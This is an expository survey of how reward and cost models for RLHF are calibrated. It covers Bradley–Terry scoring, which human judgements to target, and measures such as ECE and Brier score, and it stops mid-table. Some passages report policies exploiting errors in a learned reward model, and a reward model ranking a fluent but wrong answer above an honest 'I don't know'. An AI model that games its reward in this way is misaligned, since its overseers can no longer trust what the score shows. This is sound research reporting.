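# Calibration of learned models of human preferences and safety constraints

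## Reward models, cost models and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, that rates what it did, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so engineers fit a model to human judgements. Often they fit both a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would prefer them, and a cost model, which scores outputs or actions by how unsafe people would judge them to be. Both models imply probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a person will prefer one answer to another. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often people actually make those judgements.

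### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward for either task has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people want. People can still recognise a clean table, so the researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks.

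A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

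P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives the higher-scoring option a probability near 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

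To build a reward model for text, engineers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one score for a prompt and a response. They then train the whole model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons they have collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a single score of 4.2 cannot be read as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that using single scores for a decision such as blocking unsafe text therefore requires a further step to convert them.

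The formula also doesn't account for raters' mistakes. Its predicted probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 if the scores are far enough apart, but raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every predicted preference at 95%.

In their experiments three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and learned to raise its predicted reward, a program sent pairs of clips from its recent behaviour to the contractors, and the reward model kept refitting itself to the growing pile of answers. With language models the work more often goes in order: train a model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit the reward model, then optimise the policy against it. In that last stage the policy maximises

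E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the response and E is the average over both. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, explain the penalty by the observation that maximising the learned reward on its own makes responses worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the same reason for it, namely over-optimisation of the reward model.

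### A second model for safety

A single score has to reflect everything people care about, and some of those things conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two answers to the question of how to become a serial killer. One is complete and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, so a rater who may only say which is "better" has to weigh helpfulness against harm without recording how. Dai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers mark each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm judgements. The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with "more harmful" in place of "preferred".

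With two scores in hand, training becomes a problem in constrained reinforcement learning:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

The safety limit d is the highest expected total cost that the policy may incur. For a robot or a car, the total is the sum of the costs of all the steps in a run, usually with later steps discounted. For a language model, a whole response normally counts as one step, so its total cost is its score. Dai and colleagues enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

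They had first formulated a stricter condition, that every response to every prompt must have an acceptable cost. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. A policy may then produce some harmful responses as long as enough harmless ones offset them, which depends on the numbers the cost model assigns.

Some safety constraints don't need to be learned. An engineer can write a speed limit into a driving system in one line. But Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that much of what passengers and pedestrians would count as unsafe driving, from likely collisions to uncomfortable manoeuvres, is hard to quantify and partly a matter of judgement. Engineers could infer the constraint from demonstrations by expert drivers, but these are expensive and sometimes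 impossible to get. Asking people which of two runs looks safer costs much less. However, the system can estimate a constraint incorrectly from these comparisons, an error that can't occur with a written speed limit, even a badly chosen one.

### What calibration means

The standard definition for classifiers comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In slightly more general terms, a model is perfectly calibrated if

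P(event | stated probability p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. A reward model predicts the probability that a person prefers output A to output B. A cost model may predict the probability that a person judges one output more harmful than another, or labels a given output unsafe. A model is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies, as when it assigns 90% probability to comparisons that go the predicted way 75% of the time. It is underconfident when they are less extreme. Researchers can't measure calibration exactly on a finite sample, so they sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which gives the expected calibration error.

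Unlike calibration, accuracy depends only on how often the option with the higher probability wins, not on how high that probability was. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The newer network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly agreed. They attribute this to the training loss, which a network can still reduce by giving more extreme probabilities once it gets almost all its training examples right. The loss for reward models has the same form, so the same thing could happen there, although their experiments were on images and documents. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and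 colleagues (2026) found that accuracy and calibration are strongly but not perfectly correlated among reward models.

A model can also be well calibrated without any predictive skill. If a program randomly orders the two responses in each pair, a model that always gives the first one a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help identify which response people prefer.

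Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so errors within a group can cancel out. Thies and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. It rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, the forecast is right on average but too high for the first kind and too low for the second. *Beyond calibration* (2022) states that even a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can give individual probabilities far from the true ones. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about poems and underconfident about computer code, and still pass a calibration test that pools the two.

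To illustrate the difference between ranking and probability, suppose three answers to one prompt have scores of 3 (A), 2 (B) and 0 (C).

| Comparison | Score difference | Stated probability | After doubling every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

If people choose in the proportions shown in the third column, the original model is calibrated. Doubling every score keeps A ahead of B and B ahead of C, so both models do equally well on any test that counts correct orderings. But the doubled model is overconfident on every row. For example, it predicts 88% where people agree only 73% of the time. Halving the scores would make the model underconfident on every row, with predictions of 62%, 73% and 82%. Rescaling the scores changes every prediction except a tie, which stays at 50%.

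### When a policy trains on the number

A person who sees a stated probability of 88% when the true one is 73% may trust one answer a little too much, but may also have learned from experience to discount the figure. Training a policy involves no such discounting. It changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, and the size of a score difference determines how strongly.

In the objective with the KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so a policy trained on the overconfident model drifts further from its starting point than the engineers intended when they chose β. If they notice, they can correct this by doubling β. That correction doesn't work when the error is uneven. If the differences between scores are too large for medical questions but accurate for jokes, no single value of β is right for both.

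*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but does not need accurate probabilities, so any transformation of its scores that preserves their order is acceptable. It proposes ordinary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry training and compares the approaches across more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. The argument is right for one common use, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order matters there. Reinforcement learning, however, maximises the average score, and a transformation that preserves the order of responses can still change which policy has the higher average. If one policy's responses always score 2, and another's score 0 half the time and 3 the other half, the first has the higher average, 2 against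 1.5. Squaring every score keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so training would favour the second policy.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or check a model and the data on which the model is later used. Training a policy against a reward model routinely produces this shift, because the policy moves towards outputs that score higher than the ones people compared. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that reward models were very well calibrated when trained on comparisons of helpfulness alone, and slightly underconfident when trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. The paper concludes that the scores could be trusted to predict human preferences, at least on data like the training data.

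They then split their comparisons into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, trained policies against the first model and scored the results with the second. The two models agreed early in training, but later the second gave lower scores. This suggests that the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to the first model, which had become overconfident about the policy. The researchers do not call the test conclusive, because both models could share the same blind spots, in which case the true gap would be larger than the measured one. In one example of a possible blind spot, a reward model scored a polished answer about American presidential elections, which contained subtle mistakes, far above an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's staff had written the bad answer by hand, however, and the reward model had trained only on machine-written text.

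The direction of a cost model's error also matters. If the learned cost is too high, the policy earns less reward than it safely could. If the learned cost is too low, an unsafe policy appears to satisfy the limit, and training will use up the apparent slack to increase reward.

### Order, probability and cost value

A learned model can therefore get the order, the probabilities or the size of the costs right without getting the others right. The table showed correct order with wrong probabilities. Cost values can be wrong even when the probabilities look almost perfect.

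A cost model can rank trips correctly and still pass an unsafe robot. Suppose a delivery robot's average cost per trip must not exceed 1. Nine trips in ten have a cost of 0, but on the tenth the robot hits something and the cost is 20, so the average is 2. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs are often lopsided like this, because one collision tends to lead to further trouble. If the cost model gives the bad trip an 8, it still ranks that trip as the worst, but the learned average is 0.8 and the robot appears to meet the limit. It would take thousands of comparisons to detect this error, because under the Bradley–Terry formula people will pick out the bad trip 99.97% of the time with a gap of 8 and practically always with a gap of 20.

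## Whose preferences the predicted probability should match

Suppose a cost model gives a chatbot's reply a 70% chance of being unsafe. The figure could mean that a typical person would be 70% sure the reply is unsafe, that 70% of people would call it unsafe, or that the reply really is unsafe with 70% probability. Checking calibration requires comparing the predictions with one of these quantities, and a model that matches one can be far off on the others.

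### Three targets

The belief target is people's average confidence in a judgement. If person i gives probability b_i(x) to the claim that output x is unsafe, the target is the average of b_i(x) over all people. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, gives the example of a radiologist who is 70% confident that a scan shows cancer. The 70% describes her uncertainty rather than a frequency, because nobody examines an endless series of identical scans.

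The share target is the probability that a randomly chosen person labels x unsafe. It depends on which label people choose, regardless of how sure they are.

The correctness target is the probability that x is in fact unsafe, given what the model can observe. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist's diagnosis was right, but someone has to define "unsafe" before anyone can check a chatbot's reply. For example, a reply could count as unsafe if it breaks a written policy, or if people who follow its advice come to harm.

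These targets can lead to different actions. Suppose a user asks how to take a heart medicine during a fast, and the chatbot recommends halving the dose. The company shows replies with a risk below 20%, adds a warning between 20% and 50%, and withholds replies above 50%. Of 100 raters, 70 are certain the reply is safe. The other 30 call it unsafe, but each is only 60% sure. Pharmacists who checked many similar replies found 80% of them dangerous.

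| Target | Question | Value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How sure is the average rater that the reply is unsafe? | 18% | Show it |
| Share | How many raters call it unsafe? | 30% | Add a warning |
| Correctness | How often are replies like this dangerous? | 80% | Withhold it |

Here the company should use the correctness target, because the raters' opinions don't change what the drug does. For a joke about religion there is no equivalent of the pharmacists, and the share of people who find it offensive may be close to what the company wants to know. The belief target helps the company decide whether to gather more information. Raters who are unsure might change their minds after reading a fact sheet, while raters who are certain and still disagree probably won't.

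The usual training loss aims at the share target. If one random rater labels each item, and a share s of all raters would call it unsafe, then a model that predicts q has an expected loss of

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = s. The raters' confidence never enters the data, and correctness enters only as far as the raters are right. A perfectly trained cost model would therefore give the advice about the heart medicine a 30% risk.

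When a dataset keeps only the majority's choice, every label becomes 0 or 1, and a model that predicts the exact vote shares can look miscalibrated. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, with items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed. They built an "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only as high as the majority's share. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that agreed with the majority on 74% of items.

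When Baan and colleagues rescaled RoBERTa's scores by a constant, its ECE fell to 0.03. But the scores' average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and they matched the vote shares perfectly on fewer items. Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare the prediction with the vote share on each item. But the problem comes from using majority labels. If each item carried one randomly drawn vote instead, the oracle's ECE would shrink towards zero as the dataset grew. The same applies to an experiment by Leznik, in which a model that outputs the true probabilities has an ECE of about 0.115 at every sample size because the experiment rounds the true probabilities to 0 or 1 before the comparison.

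Vote shares can also help determine whether a system answers at all. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes a classifier that abstains when its output is too far from the distribution of the crowd's labels. For example, it would abstain if it were 95% confident about a comment on which people split evenly.

### Pairwise calibration

Even a model that predicts 50% for every pair can match the vote share on average if the responses are randomly ordered. But if 90% of people agree on the better response in each pair, every prediction is off by 40 percentage points.

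Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require a match on individual pairs. They use an ensemble, which is a set of reward functions r_1, …, r_k with weights α_1, …, α_k that add up to 1. Other researchers use ensembles to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, but here the members represent differences between people. For a prompt x and two responses y and z, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer y. The ensemble's prediction is the total weight of the functions that score y higher:

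p̂(x, y, z) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, y) > r_j(x, z)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where E averages over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting policy. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights reproduce the constant 50%. In the example above their error is 0.4² = 0.16, so they fail any strict version of this test.

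The definition depends only on which response each function scores higher, not on the size of the difference. Halpern and colleagues chose it mainly because it is easier to analyse, but also because the order of the scores largely determines what a trained policy does. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses, a calibrated Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If both responses start out equally likely, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective picks the majority's response over the other with probability σ(0.85/β), which is 70% when β is 1 but 99.98% when β is 0.1. A single reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still produce a policy that almost never gives the answer that 30% of people preferred.

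With an ensemble, engineers train a separate policy on each reward function. The service can then pick a policy at random according to the weights, let each user choose one, or show several answers side by side.

In principle a perfect ensemble always exists, with one function for each annotator, but nobody observes those functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for a single prompt with m possible responses when every vote share is known exactly, although a perfect ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions exists in that case. The proof shows that an efficient method could also determine whether any population of rankings could produce a given table of vote shares. This would in turn solve the known hard problem of ordering the points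 of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

An approximate match needs few reward functions. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On a pair where a share p* of the population prefers y, the share within the sample has variance p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error averaged over all pairs has the same bound, so at least one possible sample does that well. For a mean squared error of ε = 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, whether the population has a thousand people or a billion. Halving the gap takes four times as many functions. But the proof only shows that such an ensemble exists, and it relies on the annotators' reward functions, which nobody observes.

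An ensemble could match the vote shares and still contain a function that endorses things most people reject. Halpern and colleagues give each function a disagreement score, the probability that it contradicts a random annotator on a random pair. For any c ≥ 2, they call a function an outlier if its score exceeds c times the lowest achievable score plus (c + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and that an ensemble without them has error at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

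This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In a set of Reddit summaries that Halpern and colleagues use, the majority's share averages 84%, so even the best single function contradicts a random annotator at least 16% of the time. Because no score can exceed 100%, a function can count as an outlier there only if c is below about 6. The theorem then allows outliers to hold 19% of the weight. In MultiPref, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the majority's share averages 63%, so c has to be below 2.7 and outliers may hold 59% of the weight. The error bound after removing them is at least 0.34, whereas always predicting 50% gives an error of at most 0.25. These are worst cases, and removing outliers may do much less damage in practice. However, the score measures only distance from the crowd, so it can't distinguish a minority that has correctly spotted a danger from one that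 is wrong.

Halpern and colleagues build ensembles from real votes by training one reward model at a time. They fit the first to the observed vote shares with a squared-error loss. They then subtract the ensemble's prediction from the vote shares and train the next model so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) approximates the residual. They add this model to the ensemble, refit all the weights, and repeat. The method is a heuristic, in part because the residual can be negative and σ is always positive.

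They fitted eight reward models, all based on the language model Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets. Three of these hold human votes, with between 3,217 and 21,000 pairs and an average of 3.5 to 7.6 votes per pair. The fourth has 263,256 pairs, annotated by ten reward models instead of people. On prompts not used in training, two to four functions were enough to beat the lowest error that any single deterministic function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six. The functions' rankings of 100 responses to each of 50 prompts also differed, most on the three chatbot datasets and least on the Reddit summaries.

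However, a single deterministic function is a weak baseline. It predicts either 0 or 1 for every pair, so its squared error on a 70–30 split is at least 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model can output 70% and have no error. The result therefore doesn't show whether the ensembles predict vote shares better than one ordinary reward model trained on the same shares.

Only an ensemble can reproduce some patterns of preference. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores gives these probabilities, but three reward functions with equal weights do. But the members of a trained ensemble needn't correspond to real groups of people, because many populations would produce the same vote shares. An ensemble that matches the vote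 shares for every pair may also fail to match how people rank three or more responses.

### How far people agree about safety

Halpern and colleagues allow that people may share an intuition about goals such as safety, even though they differ on much else. If they do, the choice of target hardly matters for a cost model, because the fraction of people who call something unsafe will be close to 0 or 1 and the majority will usually be right.

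Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected evidence against this in *DICES Dataset*. They asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, and removed 19 raters whose work looked careless. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

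These totals don't prove disagreement, since everyone could have objected to the same third of the conversations. But in-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Of the 350 conversations, a filter that reproduced the crowd's majority perfectly would let through about 105 that the experts considered unsafe. If we take the experts' labels as correct, the share and correctness targets lead to different decisions, as with the heart medicine. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so "correct" here means something close to "in line with the company's policy".

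Disagreement also makes labels from small panels unreliable. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters. If a third of people find a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of three will call it unsafe 26% of the time, so the label depends on which raters are chosen.

The conversations were not typical, however. People wrote them to provoke the chatbot into bad answers, and nearly half concerned race, politics or gender. The questions also covered matters that many people wouldn't consider safety problems, such as promoting a brand. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error and badly designed questions. The data are good evidence against assuming that people agree about everything a company classes as a safety issue, though they don't show that people disagree about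 instructions for building a bomb. A cost model has to score the disputed cases as well as the clear ones.

### From annotators to human values

Suppose a model does match the annotators' vote shares on every item. It is tempting to conclude that the model is faithful to human values. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model's probabilities match the annotators' choices.
2. The annotators represent the people whom the system affects.
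3. The annotators' choices express their values.
4. Their choices do not depend on mistaken beliefs about the system.

A calibration test only checks the match with the annotators' choices. The other premises need separate evidence, and each of them can fail.

A model calibrated to its annotators can be wrong about the people affected if the two populations differ. Suppose half the annotators belong to a group in which 80% find a certain remark unsafe, while only 20% of everyone else does. A calibrated model predicts 50%. If the group makes up only a tenth of users, though, 26% of users find the remark unsafe. Engineers can correct this by reweighting the votes if they know which annotators belong to the group. But reweighting can't supply votes from people who weren't sampled, and the 104 DICES raters all came from one country. If the remark insults the group, perhaps its members' judgement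 should count for more than their number suggests, which is a moral question that no calibration measure can settle.

People's choices may not express their values when they are torn. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) question the common assumptions that comparisons of individual cases are enough to show how a person wants a decision rule to behave, and that people can always answer them decisively. Both assumptions can fail when a person has several priorities and regards each as authoritative. For example, someone might want a chatbot to respect adults' choices and also to protect people in a crisis. Asked to compare two answers to a question about overdoses, she may have no settled preference, but if she has to pick one, her choice counts as a full vote. Some datasets, such as MultiPref, let annotators declare a tie. Halpern and colleagues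 excluded ties when they computed MultiPref's vote shares, so those shares describe only the people who chose an answer.

Mistaken beliefs can distort a label even when the person's values are clear. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré describe a person's feedback as a sum over features of the behaviour, where each term is how much the person likes the feature times how strongly they believe it is present. The true value of the behaviour is the same sum with the actual strengths. If grasping is worth 1, the mistaken evaluators report 1 when the true value is 0.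 Lang and Forré prove that one could recover the true values from such feedback under certain conditions, but this requires a good enough model of what the evaluators believed.

People may also be wrong about what a system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the clip of the cliff road. If the trained car drives less well, that preference can lead it to drive off the cliff. In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove that an error of δ in the annotator's belief about the value of one action lowers the policy's expected total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.99, the loss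 could be up to 100 times the error.

They also simulated the problem on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares, where the agent moved at random some of the time. When half of its moves were random, labels based on a flawless agent led to an average return of −8.45, against −7.36 for labels based on the true level of noise. When the agent was flawless, labels based on an assumed 50% noise cut the return from 7.92 to 3.47. At 10% noise, however, labels based on the true level led to a lower return (1.47) than labels based on no noise (3.11).

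To test whether beliefs affect real annotators, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

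The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers could differ. The crash video may also have made accidents more vivid without changing what people believed about the car. But a short video seems unlikely to have changed how much anyone values safe driving, yet it changed the labels. Engineers could fit a perfectly calibrated reward model to either group's labels, and a test on more labels from the same group would reveal no calibration error.

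Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of labelling. Both would probably help, but the belief that matters is about how well the system will perform after training, which nobody knows yet when annotators give their labels.

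## How the calibration of a reward model is measured

Once engineers have decided whose judgements a reward model should match, they can check its probabilities against comparisons kept out of training. If the model gives a 70% probability that a rater will prefer one output, a single comparison isn't enough to check that figure, because the rater either picks that output or doesn't, so every method pools many comparisons.

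### The reliability curve

To draw a reliability curve for a reward model, researchers score both outputs in every held-out pair and group the pairs by the difference between the two scores. For each group, they plot the share of pairs in which raters preferred the higher-scored output against the score difference, and they draw the logistic function σ on the same axes. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the logistic curve, apart from sampling noise. Anthropic's 2022 paper used curves of this kind.

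Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, and the score differences happen to take only two values.

| Score difference | Pairs | Predicted share | Higher-scored output preferred | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 60% | 24 | 60% |
| 2.2 | 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% |

The model is calibrated on the close pairs and overconfident on the others. Since σ(1.1) is 75%, the scores in the second row are twice as far apart as they should be.

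The points rise more slowly than the logistic curve if the model is overconfident throughout, and faster if it is underconfident. Rater error can also move the points away from the curve. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the observed share levels off at 95%.

The groups have to be narrow because the logistic function is curved. If a group consists of two pairs with differences of 0 and 4, the average difference is 2 and σ(2) is 88%. But the model's predictions were 50% and 98%, which average 74%. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing the observed share with the group's average predicted probability. They often plot that probability on the horizontal axis too, so that perfect calibration appears as a diagonal line.

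When the axis shows probabilities, the order of the outputs in each pair can affect the measured calibration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested reward models for simulated robots on a dataset that always lists the preferred clip second. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives the clip it favours a 70% chance in each of 100 such pairs. That clip wins in 70 pairs, so it is listed second in those 70 and first in the other 30. The model therefore gives the second clip a 70% chance in the first group and a 30% chance in the other. The second clip wins every time, so a naive calculation finds an observed frequency of 100% in both groups. The average gap between the predicted and observed frequencies is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, although the model's true calibration error is zero.

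Zhou and Biyik's reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range for this reason. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, covers the whole range by adding a flipped copy of every pair with the opposite label. For a model that scores each output separately, the second half mirrors the first and adds no information, because the probability of B over A is one minus the probability of A over B. The missing half would matter more for a model that reads both outputs together, since it might favour whichever comes first. Researchers have to run such a model again with the outputs swapped to check for this.

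### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The ECE reduces the curve to one number. For n predictions in bins B_1, …, B_M,

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |observed share in B_m − average prediction in B_m|.

In the example above, the 60 pairs predicted at 90% have a gap of 0.15 and the 40 pairs predicted at 60% have no gap, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Because the formula uses absolute values, one needs the curve to see whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

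The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model predicts agreement at 60% for half of the pairs and 80% for the other half, and raters agree with it 70% of the time in each half. With a separate bin for each half the ECE is 0.10, but with a single bin the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because random variation in a bin with few pairs looks like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 70%, the expected gap between predicted and observed agreement is about 0.11 in a bin of 10 pairs and about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. An ECE from a small test set is therefore hard to interpret without the number of pairs in each bin.

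When the number of bins is odd, adding flipped pairs also hides any error in the middle bin. That bin then contains every close pair in both directions, so its average prediction and its observed share are both exactly 50%, even if the model is badly wrong about those pairs.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

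Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

Like the training loss, this score is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probability of each event. It also falls when a model separates clear cases from doubtful ones. Comparing three models that favour the same output in each of the 100 pairs above, but with different probabilities, shows how the score differs from the ECE.

| Model | Predictions | ECE | Brier score |
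|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% on 60 pairs, 60% on 40 pairs | 0.09 | 0.222 |
| Uniform | 69% on all 100 pairs | 0 | 0.214 |
| Corrected | 75% on 60 pairs, 60% on 40 pairs | 0 | 0.209 |

Raters preferred the response that the models rated higher 69 times out of 100, so the uniform model is calibrated on average even though it doesn't distinguish clear preferences from close calls. Its ECE is as good as the corrected model's, but its Brier score is worse. The original model does make this distinction, but its overconfidence worsens its Brier score more than the distinction improves it.

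A low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. A model that predicts 99% and is right 95% of the time has a Brier score of 0.05 and an ECE of 0.04, while one that predicts 60% and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24 and an ECE of 0. The first model is much more useful for choosing between outputs, although it is wrong five times as often as it predicts.

The two measures also ranked methods differently in Zhou and Biyik's experiments. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty in a reward model, including an ensemble of separately trained networks and their own method, which updates a small set of parameters after each comparison. Their method had the lowest ECE, but the ensemble had the lowest Brier score when the system chose its own comparisons. Both rankings are tentative because the scores come from one simulated walking task and three random seeds. The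 preferences were also simulated, generated by a program from the simulator's true rewards. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many human annotators instead, none of the five methods predicted the choices well. They suggest that the annotators' preferences may have differed too much for these methods to capture.

### Pairs, best answers and full rankings

A reward model can score any number of answers to a prompt, so its scores also imply probabilities for full rankings. These are usually calculated with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry beyond pairs. The probability that an answer ranks first is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The same rule then applies to the remaining answers for second place, and so on. A reward model that is calibrated on pairs could still be miscalibrated on full rankings, so Thies and colleagues define several kinds of calibration to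 distinguish these cases.

| Kind of calibration | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Full-rank | Whenever the model gives a particular distribution over all rankings, the rankings occur in those proportions |
| Rankwise | Whenever the model gives a particular ranking probability p, that ranking occurs in a share p of cases, whatever the model predicted for the others |
| Sub-k | The full-rank condition holds for the order within every set of k answers (k = 2 means pairs) |
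| Top-k | The full-rank condition holds for which answers take the first k places, and in what order |

Thies and colleagues prove that full-rank calibration implies the other three. None of those three implies full-rank calibration or either of the others, as long as k is small enough to leave part of the ranking undetermined. Rankwise calibration is weaker than full-rank calibration because it pools all cases in which a given ranking gets the same probability, so errors can cancel, as in the rain forecast.

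One of their counterexamples is a model that gives the correct probability for every pairwise comparison but the wrong probability for every full ranking. In this example, people rank three answers and produce each of the six possible orders equally often.

| Order | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

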